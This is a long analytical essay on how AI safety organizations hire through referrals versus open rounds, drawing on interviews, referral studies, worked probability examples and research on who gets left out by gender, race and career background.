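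Unlike the other employers, one at a small, established research organization said that finding generalists was not among its main problems. The organization had solved its latest operations difficulty by hiring someone through a referral. This suggests why well-connected employers may not notice a problem that outsiders complain about.

The sample is far too small to show how common referral hiring is, and it includes few technical organizations. The authors admit that they were inclined to find a barrier because they had faced one themselves, and that they had hoped from the start to create a fellowship for generalists. They report that participants brought up personal connections without prompting, but one of their four topics was whether referrals and fellowships worked better than open hiring, which gave participants at least some encouragement to do so.

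Their follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, adds 25 interviews, 18 with experienced career changers and seven with organization leaders or people who match candidates with jobs. Its findings on open hiring rounds differ from the earlier ones. Hiring managers reported hundreds of applications per vacancy, and one organization received 670 for a single special projects post. The findings may differ because the roles did, or because the earlier participants were thinking only of applicants they could use. Zurek has also heard that many generalist vacancies attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

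AI has made these applications harder to assess. Hiring managers complained of CVs that matched the job advert suspiciously closely, and one recruiter met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience they had listed. One interviewee said that a CV got about 30 seconds. An employer who doubts many of the applications she receives has a good reason to start with a candidate a colleague has vouched for. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to go forward, so a shortage of good applicants isn't the only reason employers turn to people they know.

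A referral also doesn't necessarily decide who gets the job. In the first study, employers filling operations posts disagreed about how much a candidate's commitment to the mission should count, but they relied most on work tests, which are scored sample tasks that imitate the job. Someone who hears about a post from a friend may therefore have to pass the same test as every other applicant, although the friend has given her a chance that others didn't get.

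Generalists are starting to get programmes of their own. Topaz describes the Generator Residency, a pilot that offers training, projects and help finding a job. MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders to its autumn 2026 fellowship. It is too early to know whether employers will trust these programmes as much as they trust the research fellowships.

### Asking around on purpose

The contacts described so far mostly came about by chance. Some organizations search their networks more deliberately. SaferAI, which researches how to model risks from AI, is a well-documented example. A staff member argued that the best possible candidate probably wouldn't respond to an advert, so SaferAI should find such people and persuade them to join.

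Employees first go through the people they know. Recruiters then ask fellowships and careers organizations such as MATS and 80,000 Hours for shortlists, and ask well-connected people for recommendations. They make these requests on a call or in person, since people rarely stop to think of names when asked by email. They also ask about a particular skill, because people asked for the best risk modeller they know may just name the most famous one. When a recruiter asks which of the risk modellers they have worked with is best at choosing important questions, people have to remember how each one worked.

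SaferAI's staff member also borrowed a technique from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI: ask someone for the best person they know, then ask that person the same thing, and so on. The staff member was sceptical at first but found that it worked well. Many people who didn't want a new job were happy to spend time suggesting others. The staff member also recommends a shared channel where any employee can post the name of someone impressive, and a database of people to stay in touch with, even when there is no vacancy.

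SaferAI uses these referrals to find candidates, and can still assess them in the same way as anyone who answers an advert. The approach reaches beyond a director's own friends, but how far depends on whom people name. In a dense network, the third or fourth person may well suggest someone the recruiter has already called, and people who tend to recommend others like themselves will also do so in a chain of referrals. SaferAI's account doesn't include figures on how many hires came from these searches, or how they compared with people who applied unprompted.

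Other organizations search for candidates on employers' behalf. 80,000 Hours (2025) restarted its headhunting programme, which it now calls sourcing. It has also used surveys to collect the details of people who want to work on the world's long-term prospects. 80,000 Hours' *Fill out this census* reports that more than 150 organizations and individuals, all hiring or looking for co-founders, received the results of one such survey. People with no friends in the field can join such a list by filling in a form, so it is a useful middle route between a public advert and a personal referral, though employers may not choose strangers from it.

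### What employers recommend and whom they hire

Advice to job seekers makes the field seem somewhat more open. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 people who ran leading organizations what sort of staff they would need, how to prepare for the jobs, and which qualities were hardest to find.

When the leaders suggested ways to prepare, they mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship (a governance programme) and then MATS. Several thought a course or fellowship could teach people with one to three years of relevant experience enough about AI for most jobs outside technical research. They strongly encouraged applicants to publish their work, because employers need to see that someone is capable, energetic and reasonable. Barnes's summary also advises going to events and getting to know people, especially in Washington,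 DC.

This is compatible with what Teichman heard, though the emphasis is different. A good blog post can bring a stranger to a director's attention, and the director may then call someone who has worked with the blogger. Barnes was also writing for a newsletter read by job hunters, who can start a blog more easily than they can get experience working with a senior researcher. He doesn't say how many leaders gave each piece of advice.

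The leaders found it hard to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. An organization whose employees are mostly English-speaking researchers in Berkeley may struggle to find some of these people by asking its staff for names.

The survey's questions were about needs and preparation, so the answers can't show how these 38 organizations found the people they already employed. An employer may sincerely recommend a course and still have made recent hires through friends. Employers may also remember a successful referral better than an applicant who came through the website.

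*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses AI safety and security vacancies that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. That is about 100 a month, a lot for a field of this size, so public advertising is clearly normal. But the adverts don't show who got the jobs. A director who advertises a post may still appoint the former colleague she had in mind from the start, or she may choose an applicant she had never heard of.

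Few employers have published figures on where their candidates come from, though Open Philanthropy released some for a 2018 recruitment round. To measure how much AI safety organizations rely on referrals, researchers would need employers to report, for each recent hire, whether anyone had vouched for the person and whether others could compete for the job.

The closest thing to a field-wide count of how people are hired covers only senior operations jobs. In mid-July 2026, a fieldbuilder who matches experienced candidates with employers looked at 27 searches for such staff over the previous six months. Only seven had ended in a hire, although many had attracted hundreds of applicants. About half of the seven, only three or four hires, came from closed rounds that outsiders could not enter. The same fieldbuilder was later following about 200 live vacancies of all kinds, of which only about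 110 were fully open to the public. The open share may be higher across the whole field, because the fieldbuilder asks hiring managers directly for vacancies and so hears about private ones that never reach a job board.

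## Does hiring through people you trust produce better hires?

People hired through referrals tend to stay longer than other new staff, but it is less clear that they do better work. In large companies they perform about as well as other employees on most measures, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison in AI safety. The closest figures come from MATS, where mentors rated fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization only slightly higher than other fellows.

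MATS found in interviews that AI safety employers still trust a colleague's recommendation more than most other evidence. They may well be right, but that depends heavily on who is recommending whom.

### How a referral could improve a hire

The most obvious benefit is better information about candidates. A former colleague has seen a candidate miss a deadline and argue with a manager, which an interviewer won't see in an hour. Economists have found indirect signs that employers know more about the people their staff refer. IZA World of Labor's *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, a review by the economist Mitchell Hoffman, describes a large US financial institution where referred employees started on higher pay than others, but the gap gradually closed. German data show a similar pattern. This makes sense if employers are surer about referred recruits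 from the start, because they will probably offer less to recruits they are unsure about and raise their pay once they have done well.

A referral also changes who applies. Someone with a friend inside an organization can find out beforehand that the director rewrites everyone's drafts. If this puts her off, the organization loses a candidate who might have left within a year anyway. The friend also makes a selection when he thinks of her rather than somebody else. Hoffman describes an experiment in an online labour market in which the researchers hired every applicant, referred or not, so that an employer's choices could not distort the comparison. The referred workers were more productive. In another study, truck drivers tended to refer people whose mileage and accident records resembled their own, which suggests that a referral from an excellent employee is worth more than one from a mediocre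 one.

Referrers have a reputation to protect, which should make them careful. In a small field, they may need the same director's trust again when they want a job or recommend another former student. But they also have a relationship with the candidate to protect. A researcher who gives his housemate a lukewarm reference may damage a friendship with someone he will keep meeting at conferences. Which pressure is stronger presumably depends on whether the referrer is closer to the candidate or to the employer.

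Finally, a referrer who works at the organization can help the newcomer settle in, and the newcomer may work harder to avoid embarrassing the referrer. *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) found a hint of this at a European grocery chain that paid most of its referral bonus only if both people stayed for five months. During those months, referred staff were absent 36% less often than other new staff, though this result was only marginally significant, and there was no sign of a difference afterwards. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues suggest that the newcomers may have been trying not to get fired before their friends received the money.

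An employer can get much of these benefits while still hiring through an open competition. A director can phone a former colleague about someone who applied through the website, and can ask an experienced employee to look after a new hire who knows nobody there.

### What an endorsement is worth

An example with invented numbers helps show how much the referee matters. Suppose 1,000 people are interested in a job, and 100 of them (10%) would be strong hires. An interviewer passes 70% of the strong candidates and 30% of the weak ones, which is 70 strong candidates and 270 weak ones. Someone who passes therefore has a 21% chance of being strong (70 in 340). This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

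Suppose the employer instead asks a colleague with high standards, who would endorse 80% of the strong candidates and 10% of the weak ones. Or suppose he asks a loyal friend of the candidates, who would endorse 95% of the strong ones and 60% of the weak ones.

| Source of the "yes" | Strong candidates approved (of 100) | Weak candidates approved (of 900) | Chance that an approved candidate is strong |
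|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| Colleague with high standards | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Loyal friend | 95 | 540 | 15% |

The friend approves more of the strong candidates than the colleague does, but he also approves 540 weak ones, so his endorsement is worth less than an interview. The value of an endorsement depends on how much more likely the referee is to endorse a strong candidate than a weak one, which is why employers want a calibrated reference. The colleague is eight times as likely to endorse a strong candidate, and the friend only about 1.6 times.

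The friend's refusal to endorse someone is slightly stronger evidence than the colleague's. The friend declines to endorse only 5 strong candidates and 360 weak ones, so a person he won't recommend has about a 1% chance of being strong, compared with about 2% for someone the colleague won't recommend. A director who can only reach a candidate's close friends should therefore pay more attention to their hesitation than to their praise.

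Several pieces of evidence are better than one if they are independent. A candidate who passes the interview and has the colleague's endorsement has about a 67% chance of being strong, assuming errors in the two are unrelated. Without the interview, independent endorsements from two such colleagues would raise the chance from 47% with one endorsement to 88%. But if the second colleague is only repeating what she heard from the first, as can easily happen in a dense network, the chance stays at 47%.

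The share of strong people in the pool also matters. If 30% of the candidates were strong, perhaps because they had all completed a selective fellowship, a candidate who did well in the same mediocre interview would have a 50% chance of being strong. That is slightly higher than the chance for a candidate endorsed by a colleague in the original pool. An employer with a good pool can therefore rely less on whom its staff know.

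The example so far assumes that the colleague can judge all 1,000 people, which no real colleague could do. If she knows a typical 50 of them, five are strong, and she will endorse about four of those five and four or five of the weak ones. Nearly half the people on the employer's short list will be strong, but it will leave out the other 96 strong candidates. If strong candidates differ a lot among themselves, the best of her four will probably not be as good as the best of all 100. Referrals may therefore work well for avoiding bad hires but poorly for finding outstanding ones.

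Nobody has measured these rates for referees in AI safety. Employers who rely on referrals assume that their contacts are more like the colleague than the friend, but one person can be both, because people in this field share houses as well as offices.

### What large employers have found

*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) uses personnel records from nine large firms in the call-centre, trucking and high-tech industries. Referred applicants had similar skills on paper to other applicants, but they were more likely to get a job offer and more likely to accept it.

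Once hired, referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures, although referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred workers in high-tech produced more patents. The clearest difference was that referred workers were much less likely to quit. In call centres and trucking, where Burks and colleagues could estimate the profit from each worker, referred workers were substantially more profitable, mostly because the firms spent less on recruiting them and had to replace them less often.

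Referred workers did better than others in the online experiment but only about as well in these firms. Hoffman's review suggests that the firms' own selection may explain part of the difference. Suppose referred applicants are better on average, so a firm accepts half of them but only the top tenth of the strangers. The strangers it hires may then be just as good as the referred workers, because it selected them more strictly. Studies that compare only the people who got jobs can therefore miss a difference between the applicants. Other such studies have found referred staff to be more productive, less productive or about the same.

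Friebel and colleagues ran an experiment, which is rare in research on hiring, with a grocery chain in an eastern European country that was losing about 60% of its shop staff every year. They randomly assigned each of the chain's 238 stores to one of five groups. One group carried on as before. In another, managers told staff how to refer a friend but offered no money. In the other three, staff could earn €50, €90 or €120 for a successful referral, depending on the group. The largest bonus was about 40% of a cashier's monthly take-home pay. The trial lasted 13 months and covered more than 10,000 workers.

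Staff at the grocery chain referred only 88 people under the referral program, and the chain hired 85 of them. Referrals made up 5% of new hires in the stores with the largest bonus, and nobody referred anyone in the stores with no bonus. When the researchers asked why there were so few referrals, people mostly said that grocery store jobs were unattractive. Staff may hesitate to recommend such a job to a friend.

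In any given month, the few workers hired through a referral were 45% less likely to leave than similar workers hired without one. This advantage shrank as the bonus grew, from 85% in the €50 stores to 40% in the €90 stores and 35% in the €120 stores. The likely reason is that people become less choosy about whom they recommend when they have more to gain. In AI safety, the gain might be a friend's company at work or a favour in return, and an employer cannot easily see either.

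Overall staff turnover fell by about 15% in stores with a referral programme. It fell by about the same amount in stores where staff could refer friends but received no bonus, even though no one there had made a referral. Friebel and colleagues estimate that 95% of the resulting savings came from workers who had not been referred, including many who had joined before the programme began.

They then told store managers and cashiers about this and asked for an explanation. Two thirds of the 222 managers and half of the 113 cashiers chose the explanation that staff felt respected because the company had involved them in hiring, or liked having a say in whom they worked with. These are opinions given after the event, but they fit the finding that larger bonuses did not make staff noticeably more likely to stay. If people had stayed in the hope of earning a bonus, larger bonuses would probably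 have kept more of them.

### Why these studies don't settle the matter for AI safety

Both studies rely heavily on how long people stay. A grocery chain that loses most of its cashiers every year benefits from almost anyone who doesn't leave. Staying is a much worse measure of success for a research group, since a weak researcher who stays for five years may take up more of the senior staff's time than one who leaves after six months. Patents, which Burks and colleagues examined, are the closest measure of research output in either study, and referred workers did better on this measure. But those workers were at large technology firms, where the researchers could not calculate profits per worker as they did for truckers and call-centre staff.

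Grocery jobs are also very different from AI safety jobs. Friebel and colleagues chose a grocery chain partly because cashiers need almost no qualifications. The chain hired 97% of the people its staff referred, compared with roughly 20% of other applicants. An AI safety employer presumably rejects a far larger share of referred candidates, and needs referrers who can judge whether someone would be good at the job. The researchers say their analysis does not cover high-skill jobs. They think similar benefits are possible there, but note that people in such jobs may already feel respected.

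In a group of nine, most staff probably have some influence over hiring already, so a referral scheme might add little. If the cashiers did value having a say, an employer could also give staff a say by inviting them to meet the finalists in an open hiring round.

Neither study randomized who was referred. Friebel and colleagues randomly assigned referral programmes, which gives good evidence about the programmes, but their comparison of referred and other workers could still reflect differences between people who have friends at the firm and people who don't. Hoffman wrote the review and co-wrote both studies, so the three sources are not fully independent.

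Such work would be hard to repeat in AI safety because the field has too few people. Suppose that half of referred hires and 40% of other hires are excellent. An employer would want to know about a difference that large, but to detect it reliably by the usual statistical standards, researchers would have to follow nearly 400 hires of each kind. That is more people in total than the 604 technical staff McAleese counted in the whole field. An organization that makes three hires a year can't tell from its own records whether referrals produce better hires.

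Even managers' own impressions are lopsided, because they see how the people they hired turned out but seldom how the people they rejected would have done. A director who hires a friend's former student and is pleased with her will feel that the method works, but he won't know whether a rejected applicant would have been better. In an EA Forum discussion about hiring, one participant proposed letting a few randomly chosen rejected candidates through to the next stage to see how they did. Another suggested watching how rejected applicants fare at similar organizations, which costs nothing and is easier in a small field.

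### The case for informal references

Michelle Hutchinson's *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (October 2025) defends informal references, which are conversations with people the applicant did not list as referees. Hutchinson has hired staff and sometimes made grants in effective altruism for over ten years. She mostly describes what has worked for her and gives no figures.

She first points out that industries expect very different things from a reference. A large company or local council may confirm only that someone held a job between two dates. This avoids arguments over bad references and stops managers from using references to threaten staff or help relatives. Academics write long letters comparing a student with others they have taught. Start-up founders sometimes advise talking to as many people as possible.

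Hutchinson thinks some of this variation is due to the stakes. A council can cope with one mediocre employee, but a mediocre early hire could sink a start-up. The size of the field matters too. Recruiters looking for senior lawyers know people who have worked with most of the candidates, and can expect honest answers about them because everyone involved will have to deal with each other again. Effective altruism and AI safety are similarly small.

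She most wants to hear from someone who has worked with both her and the applicant, because she already has some idea of how good that referee is at the relevant skills and how effusive they tend to be. She is trying to find out whether the referee is more like the colleague with high standards or the loyal friend in the example with invented numbers.

Hutchinson also argues against ignoring people who have a conflict of interest. One organization she worked for did not let departing employees help choose their successors, because they might favour people like themselves. She found this "kind of crazy", since nobody knew more about the job. The people who know a candidate's work best are often those who like the candidate or stand to gain from his success. For example, someone in the same lab as a grant applicant knows how good he is, but also benefits from the prestige if the lab wins more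 grants. She advises giving an opinion less weight the more serious the conflict is.

This is partly right. Suppose closeness makes the colleague in the example twice as likely to endorse a weak candidate, so that she approves 20% of them instead of 10%. Her endorsement then raises the chance that the candidate is strong to 31% instead of 47%. That is still better than the interview, and an employer who refused to hear her would lose that information. But it is hard to know how much to discount her opinion. If friendship has made her approve 60% of weak candidates, her opinion is almost useless, and she may not realize it. Other people also have to trust that the employer made the discount. A friendship can damage that trust even when nobody finds clear evidence of bias, as happened with CEA's harassment investigation.

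*What I've learned from informal background checks in EA* supports Hutchinson's view from outside formal hiring. The writer sometimes checks up on fairly influential people before working with them or taking their money, and thinks that references the person supplies reveal little. The writer finds it more useful to ask a trusted mutual contact who has worked with the person, ideally on something that went badly. Asking what went wrong and how the person dealt with it makes it harder for a loyal friend to answer with general praise.

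The writer, who claims no expertise, has decided against getting closer to someone only a couple of times, each time because small signs had added up, and says others might have seen the same signs and gone ahead. That is a reasonable way to choose whom to work with when there are other options. It is more worrying in hiring if several employers ask the same few contacts, because one person's vague unease could then count against a candidate with all of them.

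Job seekers can make similar enquiries. Hutchinson encourages applicants to ask about their future manager and colleagues before accepting an offer, preferably by talking to people who have left and can speak more freely. One reader agreed and advised prospective doctoral students to ask a supervisor's recent graduates what the training led to. This will be easier for applicants with friends in the field.

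### Bias, consent and what referees may say

Many readers of Hutchinson's post agreed with her. In the most detailed reply, someone else who hires in effective altruism said informal references were useful but worried that they were becoming more common and could introduce a lot of bias. This commenter now declines most requests for them and usually asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's consent first.

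Part of the commenter's objection is about trust. Hiring managers had asked the commenter for informal references on people the commenter was managing at the time. Those employees had often mentioned that they were looking for another job, but if they hadn't, the call would have revealed their search to their boss. Because of this risk, Holloway's *Checking References*, part of a general recruitment guide, warns employers always to get a candidate's consent before contacting anyone at the candidate's current workplace. In AI safety it can be hard to tell who counts as a colleague. A recruiter who asks a friend about a candidate at a party may be talking to the candidate's housemate or the partner of the candidate's manager.

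The commenter suggested asking whether the candidate would be comfortable with the call if she knew about it. Often it seemed that she would not be. A candidate who doesn't know about the call can't correct a mistake made in it, or explain that the referee once applied for the same promotion as she did. The commenter accepted that some of these calls are justified, but thought candidates should at least know that the employer might speak to people they had not named.

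Secret references also occur outside this field. In *42% of job references are secret*, Snyder, a former employer at the software company Textio, counted 48 calls asking for a reference, 20 of which came without the candidate's request. One person's telephone log cannot show how common the practice is elsewhere.

Legal constraints can also distort references. Someone who has dismissed an employee may have signed a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticize that person. The commenter had found this especially likely when the employee was hired through an employer of record, a company that formally employs staff on another organization's behalf. A referee bound by such a clause may have to decline without being able to say why, and the caller may then take the refusal as a bad sign. In the numerical example, a colleague's refusal to endorse a candidate cut the chance that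 the candidate was strong from 10% to about 2%. That estimate would be badly wrong if she had refused for legal reasons.

The bias the commenter feared could arise when an employer hears a candidate praised before reading her application, and so may read it more generously. An EA Forum user noticed that a CEA application form asked whether anyone involved in effective altruism had referred the applicant. The user worried that managers would keep referred applicants in the process for too long, wasting the applicants' time as well as their own. Applicants might also rely on the referrer's name and put too little work into the rest of the form.

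A simple remedy is to leave references until late in the hiring process. Holloway recommends this because the candidate has to ask for a favour and references take up everyone's time. A participant in the discussion under *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round*, about recruitment at the Effective Altruism Foundation, similarly said that applicants hesitate to bother a senior person until they know an employer is seriously considering them. The participant suggested asking for references when the employer is deciding on offers, so that applicants who don't get that far have not used up their referees' goodwill. By then the employer has also judged the candidate's own work, so a friend's opinion can no longer influence that judgement.

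The critical commenter's best hires had almost always come from a carefully designed process. The only exceptions were people the commenter had already worked with extensively, which the commenter considered some evidence for hiring people one knows to be good. But the commenter often knew nobody who was right for a job, and expected this practice to lower the risk of a bad hire and probably also the chance of an exceptional one. Organizations that hired informally also seemed to the commenter less happy with their hires, though the commenter was not very confident of this.

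### Speed and cost

Hiring through referrals should cost less, because the employer has fewer applications to read and fewer people to interview. Burks and colleagues found that referred workers were more profitable partly because they cost less to recruit. For AI safety, however, there seem to be no published figures on how quickly referrals fill a post compared with open hiring rounds, or on what either costs.

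*From job posting to hire* describes an open hiring round in a neighbouring field, at a group that promotes effective giving (donating to the charities that do the most good). The group received 424 applications and hired three people, one of them part-time. Staff spent about 160 hours on the round: 20 designing it, 40 publicising it and 100 reviewing candidates. That is about 53 hours per hire, and 14 minutes of reviewing per application. Candidates who reached the end spent about six hours each.

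The organizer later estimated that a closed round would have taken only 40 hours, 120 fewer than the open one. To judge whether the extra time was worthwhile, the organizer assumed that an hour of a new employee's work was worth a quarter of an hour of the organizer's own, and that the best people available through direct referrals would have been half as valuable as the people hired. On those assumptions, two full-time hires from the open round would be worth 500 more hours of the organizer's time over a year than two hires from referrals.

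The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the open round's hires were twice as good, for which there is no independent evidence. But a much smaller difference would be enough. On the same figures, the open round's hires make up for the extra 120 hours within a year if they are 24% more valuable than hires from the referral pool, and within two years if they are 12% more valuable. A research group in which only one senior person can judge the applications might value the 120 hours much more highly. The calculation also leaves out the time spent by the several hundred applicants who did not get a job.

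Others on the EA Forum have argued that organizations should stop running elaborate open rounds by default when a targeted search would be more efficient. One participant in such a debate said they would change their mind if someone showed that hiring through networks raised the risk of a disastrous hire enough to outweigh its lower cost. An opponent replied that a bad hire is very expensive because the organization has to deal with the disruption, dismiss the person and recruit again. The opponent also said they had never seen a sizable study in which hiring through networks outperformed hiring rounds.

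## Who is left out when hiring runs through personal networks?

Hiring through personal networks leaves out people whom nobody in the organization knows, even when every referrer is honest and everyone they recommend could do the job well. In AI safety, the people most likely to miss out are those who live far from the field's main cities, built their careers in other professions, or can't afford months of unpaid preparation.

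It is harder to say whether referrals also keep a workforce mostly male or mostly white. Research on gender suggests that referrals keep some mostly male workplaces that way but make the staff more mixed in others. One might expect the first result, because people tend to recommend others like themselves.

### How an imbalance fades or lasts

Suppose an organization's staff are 80% group A and 20% group B, but the people who could do its jobs are split evenly between the two. The groups could be men and women, or people who entered the field through effective altruism (EA) and people who did not. Each cohort of 100 staff recommends the 100 people who will replace it, and the organization hires nobody else.

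If everyone recommends their own group 80% of the time, the 80 A members recommend 64 As and 16 Bs, while the 20 B members recommend 16 Bs and 4 As. The next cohort is therefore 68% A, the one after that is 61% A, and the share keeps falling towards 50%. A members favour their own group just as strongly throughout, but there are so many of them that in the first round they recommend as many Bs as the B members do.

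Now suppose B members recommend another B only half the time, perhaps because most people they have met since joining the field are As. A's share falls to 74% in the next cohort and then settles near 71%.

| Cohort | A's share if both groups recommend their own 80% of the time | A's share if B members recommend Bs only 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting staff | 80% | 80% |
| First | 68% | 74% |
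| Second | 61% | 72% |
| Third | 56% | 72% |
| Long run | 50% | 71% |

*Tipping points* (Rubineau and Fernandez, 2015) gives a general formula for how referrals shape the make-up of an organization with two groups, A and B. If a is the proportion of A members' referrals that go to As, and b is the proportion of B members' referrals that go to Bs, A's long-run share is (1 − b) ÷ (2 − a − b). The make-up of the original staff affects the long-run share only if nobody ever refers anyone from the other group, in which case the make-up never changes.

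Among Americans surveyed in 2012 who had referred someone to their own employer, 78% of men had most recently referred a man, and 76% of women had most recently referred a woman. At those rates, men's share of a workforce would settle at about 52%. Rubineau and Fernandez therefore argue that people's tendency to refer others of their own gender is, by itself, more likely to even out a workforce than to keep it lopsided.

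Other habits can still favor one group, however. If both groups recommend their own members 80% of the time but A members make referrals twice as often, A's share settles at about 69%. Differences in who applies have an even larger effect. Suppose women who hear about a job are half as likely to apply as men who hear about it. An open hiring round in an evenly split pool would then attract one woman for every two men. If the organization hired only through referrals, and men and women each shared openings with their own sex 80% of the time, women would eventually make up 18% of the staff, because each cohort would have fewer women to tell other women about the next vacancies.

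Rubineau and Fernandez applied their model to records from three American employers to project where referral habits would lead. At a call centre, women made up 70% of the staff and 65% of the people who had applied without a referral, and the model projected that referrals would raise their share to about 71%. At a multinational company, women made up 48% of the staff and 40% of the unreferred applicants, and the projected share was 50%. The result for a factory fell between these two. Nobody has checked whether the workplaces reached the projected shares.

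The imbalance may also take a very long time to even out. If a research team with eight A members and two B members hires two people a year and loses nobody, it will have 20 staff after five years. If everyone recommends their own group 80% of the time, about 73% of the staff will be As, compared with 65% if the team had hired evenly from the whole pool. In the first year, an A candidate is about twice as likely as an equally good B candidate to get one of the jobs, and fairer odds in 20 years will do little to help that B candidate.

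Open hiring can change where a group's share settles, as well as how fast it gets there. If the organization in the second example filled half its posts from the evenly split pool, A's share would settle at about 59% instead of 71%.

### When men could have recommended women

An experiment in Malawi, reported in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018), found referral habits much like those in the second example. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, put up flyers inviting people to take a test for jobs as survey interviewers. Women made up 38% of the 816 people who came. The researchers offered each applicant a fee for referring a friend or relative, and chose at random who had to refer a man, who had to refer a woman and who could refer either.

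Applicants who could choose whom to refer chose a woman 30% of the time. Men chose a woman 23% of the time, and women 43%. If an employer hired only through people who refer women at those rates, the formula gives a long-run workforce that is 71% male.

The men did know suitable women. Those who had to refer a woman brought someone in just as often as those who had to refer a man, and overall the women they brought were as likely to pass the test. Beaman and colleagues can't say for certain why the men seldom chose women when they could refer anyone. One possibility is that people mention a vacancy to the next person they talk to, and men spend more of their time with other men.

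Beaman and colleagues tested whether men would refer more women if they had a stronger reason to find the best candidate. They offered some applicants a larger fee if the person they referred passed. Men who could choose anyone still referred women only 21% of the time. The larger fee led men who had to refer a man to bring better candidates, but it did not have that effect on men who had to refer a woman. Of the people referred by men on the larger fee, 62% of the men and 41% of the women passed. These men may have known less about which women would do well. This is discouraging for AI safety, where employers rely on referrers' concern for their reputations to make them choose carefully.

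Asking women for names would not have solved the problem either. Women referred women more often than men did, but their referrals passed somewhat less often than men's, though that gap could be due to chance. Qualified women made up 19% of the people who answered the flyers and 14% of the people referred.

The referrers in Malawi were applicants, not employees, and might have been reluctant to introduce a strong rival. Beaman and colleagues found no sign of this when they made the competition more obvious to some applicants. The labour market in Malawi is also very different from the one in Berkeley or London. But the experiment suggests that when an AI safety director asks colleagues whom they know, she could easily also ask which women they know who could do the job. The first question will bring up the names that come to mind first, and the second may bring up good candidates they would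 otherwise not have mentioned.

### Who does the referring

Employers can also change which of their staff make referrals. *Missing Links* (Rubineau and Fernandez, 2013) simulated a firm of 333 people that hired half its new staff through referrals, for a job in which 65% of the other applicants were women. The simulation used patterns of behavior that earlier studies had recorded in real workplaces. For example, women referred people slightly more often than men, and staff became more likely to leave once the person who had referred them left.

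The referrals made the job even more female, by as much as a 12% bias towards women in hiring would have. That is almost three times the hiring bias that researchers had measured at a real call centre with a similar workforce. When Rubineau and Fernandez had men do more of the referring and adjusted some of the other habits, the effect shrank by 79%, even though the firm hired just as many people through referrals and its staff knew the same sorts of people.

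The tendency of referred employees to refer others, one of the habits in the simulation, may be especially relevant to AI safety. At the call centre, they were about four times as likely as other staff to refer someone. If the same were true of an AI safety organization where half the staff had been referred by friends, that half would make four fifths of the next referrals. A newcomer from another field might know excellent candidates but not think to suggest them, or might assume her suggestions would carry little weight.

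Hiring a woman may still lead to hiring others like her former colleagues. *The Trojan-horse mechanism* (Arvidsson, Collet and Hedström, 2021) used Swedish records of everyone who worked in the Stockholm area between 2000 and 2017, about 700,000 people at a time. When someone moved from one workplace to another, the chance that a colleague would make the same move the following year rose 3.7 times for colleagues of the same gender and 3.3 times for those of the other gender.

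Workplaces can become more mixed when people follow former colleagues to new jobs. Suppose a woman leaves an engineering firm where almost everyone is a man and joins an office staffed mostly by women. Her move makes both places less mixed. But most of her former colleagues are men, so anyone who follows her will probably be a man, and he will make the office more mixed. In the Stockholm data, when people left a workplace where fewer than a tenth of their colleagues shared their gender, about 90% of those who followed them were of the other gender. When Arvidsson and colleagues removed this effect from a simulation of the Stockholm labour market, men and women became considerably more segregated.

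The Swedish records don't show whether the first person recommended the others or whether they just heard that she liked her new job. Still, an AI safety group that wants a wider range of staff should probably consider where its new hires have worked as well as who they are. A man from a health ministry may know dozens of experienced administrators, many of them women, while a woman who has spent her whole career in the same few Berkeley offices will mostly know people the group already knows.

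### Evidence on race

Research on race gives less reason to expect that referrals will make hiring more equal. A US study summarized by NC State University (2016) found that employers were more likely to recruit through social networks in labour markets where most workers were white, whatever the city or type of job. James Elliott, one of the researchers, said that when minority workers got a job through an unsolicited tip, it tended to be in a place where such tips then became scarce. They would therefore have had fewer tips to pass on.

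Personal networks also produced fewer job offers for Black job seekers than for white ones, according to Contexts' *Racial Disparities in Job Seeking*, even though both groups were equally likely to hear about openings through friends, relatives and acquaintances. The finding comes from the sociologists David Pedulla and Devah Pager, who studied more than 2,060 American job seekers over 18 months. The Russell Sage Foundation describes two likely reasons. Black applicants less often knew someone at the company they were applying to, and the people they did know were less likely to recommend them or put them in touch with others.

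If the same is true in AI safety, telling outsiders to go to more conferences won't be enough. Someone may meet 20 people at a conference and still have nobody who will call a director on her behalf. There seem to be no comparable studies of race or gender in AI safety hiring, so it is unclear how much of this applies there.

### What experienced outsiders encounter

More is known about how the field treats people from other careers, although the evidence comes from a small number of interviews. The two professionals who studied generalist hiring in 2026 based their follow-up mostly on 18 career changers, who had worked an average of 15 years in areas such as government, law, health care and technology. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated of their careers.

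Most of these career changers got in touch after the pair's first article, which argued that outsiders had no reliable way into generalist jobs. People who had struggled were presumably more likely to respond than people who had found a job quickly. The pair also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still looking, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

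Five people involved in hiring described questions that were supposed to test a candidate's values but mostly tested whether she knew the community. Employers asked which events she had attended and which programmes she had taken part in, and noticed whether she used the right vocabulary. People can usually learn these things only by spending time in the community, so an outsider with 20 years' experience of running a hospital department would do badly on all of them.

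Three organizations also said they found it hard to interpret credentials from outside the field. A hiring manager who has worked only in AI safety may not know whether managing a £5 million budget in local government is impressive. One candidate had about 15 years' experience in senior digital product jobs, but the organizations they approached couldn't think of any way to use it.

Nine candidates said they didn't know what employers were looking for. One, who had a decade of product experience, was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count or whom it would impress. Another described the same experience differently to different organizations, stressing either commitment to the cause or competence, depending on what each seemed to want. The employers may not have known either. Someone who matches candidates with jobs said organizations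 had asked for people with taste, judgement and a unique online presence, without defining any of these.

Vague criteria like these favour people with friends inside the organization. A friend can explain that a director cares mostly about clear writing, or that nobody reads the second essay on the application form. One candidate described the field as having "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand".

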